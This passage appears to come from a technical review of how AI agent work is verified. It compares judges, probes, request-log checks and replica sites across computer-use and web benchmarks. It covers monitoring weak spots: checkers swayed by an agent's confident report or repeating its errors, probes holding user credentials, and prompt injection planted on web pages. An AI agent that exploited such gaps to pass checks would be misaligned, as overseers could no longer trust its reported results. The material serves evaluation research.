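Specifying where the probe should look makes a large difference. In one case, the judge had to determine whether LibreOffice's Presenter Console feature was off. The trained judge's check named Tools → Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When the check didn't name a location, the probe searched for nine steps without finding it.

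The trained judge has only four billion parameters, but it agreed with the official scripts slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did in the same role on OSWorld, and clearly more often on the phone benchmark MobileWorld:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B model | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.75% |
| Same model before training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |

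On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the scripts in 74.1% of cases without the probe, about eight points lower than with it. The judge was not trained on the other two benchmarks, and it performed poorly on websites. The researchers also kept only runs that ended the same way in six repetitions, a condition that many tasks on live sites would not meet.

This method needs no shell or database, so a probe could in principle open a shop's order history and look for the cartridge. But the probe would be logged in as the user, and only its instructions keep it from changing anything. On the desktop, those instructions also include the administrator password. Google's system is safer in this respect because it allows only a fixed list of read-only commands and then checks that the stored data hasn't changed.

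**State without an answer key.** Access to the state does not by itself make a judge reliable. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for OSWorld 2.0 that works mostly through code and has an independent check at the end. The checker gets the user's instruction and can run shell commands, read files and query the structure of web pages. It isn't given a record of what the agent did or said, so a confident report can't affect its verdict. Like Google's VeriCUA, the checker depends on the machine's files and would lose most of its evidence on a third-party site.

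When the check rejects a result, the agent gets up to three chances to repair it. These were the final verdicts on the 105 tasks that reached the check:

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks from the benchmark | 28 | 1 |
| Less than full marks | 68 | 8 |

The check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results. It works well for structural faults, such as a calendar import that saved only 8 of 14 events. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values. If the agent mistakes an outdated email for the current one, a checker that reads the same emails is likely to make the same mistake. The benchmark's own script catches the error because a person has already worked out the answer.

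The check still helped, as the share of tasks with full marks fell from 26.9% to 23.1% without it. The 68 also include results that missed only one checkpoint, and exclude errors the agent fixed after an earlier rejection.

### Reading the browser's requests

When the agent presses the order button, the browser sends the shop a request. A made-up example is

`POST /checkout item=BK-204&quantity=1&delivery=express`

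The user's own browser can log this, so a checker can identify exactly which item the agent ordered without reading the shop's database or guessing from the screen.

ServiceNow's repaired version of WebArena typically checks tasks that require the agent to reach a page or change something against logs of the browser's requests and the site's responses, saved in the standard HTTP Archive format. Because the logs are saved, a tester can correct a faulty check and rescore old runs without repeating them. The checks also still work after a page redesign if the underlying request stays the same.

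They do depend on the agent's route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes a complete program before it sees any content from the site, so instructions planted on a page can't redirect it. The program mostly calls the site's API and uses browser automation for whatever the API lacks. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser.

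An agent like Baya can put the right cartridge in the cart without sending the request that the shop's web form sends. A check that expects the form's request would then reject correct work, as would a comparison with a recorded demonstration. The check's writer has to know every request that has the same effect, and Chow and colleagues show how hard that is even on WebArena's own sites. For example, the shop's documentation describes product options as optional, but its server rejects a request for a pair of shoes without a size and color. On a commercial site, the check's writer would have to work out such rules from the outside.

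A request also shows only what the agent asked for. The shop may decline the card or have run out of cartridges, so the checker has to read the response as well. Some sites report such problems in a sentence on an otherwise normal page, so the checker must again interpret text.

For tests on live sites, a tester could let the agent press the order button and have the browser block the request that places the order. The shop would receive no order, but the tester could still read the item, quantity and address, and would know that the agent had chosen to submit. This would give better evidence than stopping the agent before its last click. However, the tester would need to identify the request in advance, since failing to block it would place a real order. The method also can't test what happens after submission, such as how the agent responds when the shop rejects the card.

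### Moving the task to a replica

Replica sites help researchers compare or train agents, but they don't help a user find out whether an order on a real shopping site went through.

How developers build a replica affects what it leaves out. WebArena's shop runs on Magento, which is real shop software, so it has awkward rules like the one about shoe sizes. A replica that developers build by looking at a commercial site may have the right buttons but accept an incomplete order. An agent could then succeed on the replica with steps that would fail on the original.

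Sun and colleagues ran most of their web tasks on live sites, because they consider a snapshot too unrealistic, but used self-hosted mirrors for some tasks that need a login. They discarded runs in which a site persistently blocked the agent. This is sensible for a test of judges, but it means the results provide little evidence of how well a judge would handle a run that ends at a CAPTCHA.

Researchers can also use replicas to measure how reliable a judge is before using it on a live site. Agents do the tasks on the replica, a script reads the database, and the researchers count how often the judge agrees with the script. On 715 recorded WebArena runs, Google's VeriCUA agreed with the official scripts on 82.7%, and a judge that used a single call agreed on 79.6%.

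Errors in the scripts make this comparison less reliable. The paper found 81 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena in which VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the script's. Another model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA in 51 of them and with the script in 20, and its judgment was uncertain in the other 10. That model may make the same mistakes as VeriCUA, so people would have to read the disputed runs before treating either verdict as correct.

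### What the screen cannot settle

Yang and colleagues give a simple argument for why better vision has a limit. Let s be the state of the computer and f(s) the screenshot it produces. Two different states, s₁ and s₂, can produce the same screenshot:

f(s₁) = f(s₂)

Two application states can produce the same screenshot even when only one of them satisfies the user. A judge that has only the screenshot must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula that adds up a column, or somebody may have typed the number. If the user asked for a formula, only the first is correct.

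A judge that can operate the spreadsheet can click on the cell to distinguish two states that look the same in a single screenshot. It can also open an order page to check a delivery date that appears only there. A probe can therefore do better than a judge of screenshots when the interface shows evidence that is missing from the recording.

Clicking through an interface can't reveal a field that the interface never displays. If a shop holds a payment for a fraud check but shows the customer only "order received", the held order looks the same as an accepted one on every page the customer can open. The request log won't distinguish them either, unless the shop's response includes the hold. A careful judge should abstain here, as Google's VeriCUA does when it doesn't have enough evidence. A judge that has to answer yes or no will usually answer yes, because the page looks like a success.

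Some outcomes aren't settled when the agent stops. If the shop cancels the order on Thursday, neither a judge nor a script with access to the shop's database could have detected that on Wednesday. The user can have the judge check the order page again on Friday, but the judge then also has to decide who was at fault for the cancellation. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, the agent would get full credit for the process but fail on the outcome if the shop ran out of stock, and would lose credit for both if it had entered the wrong postcode.
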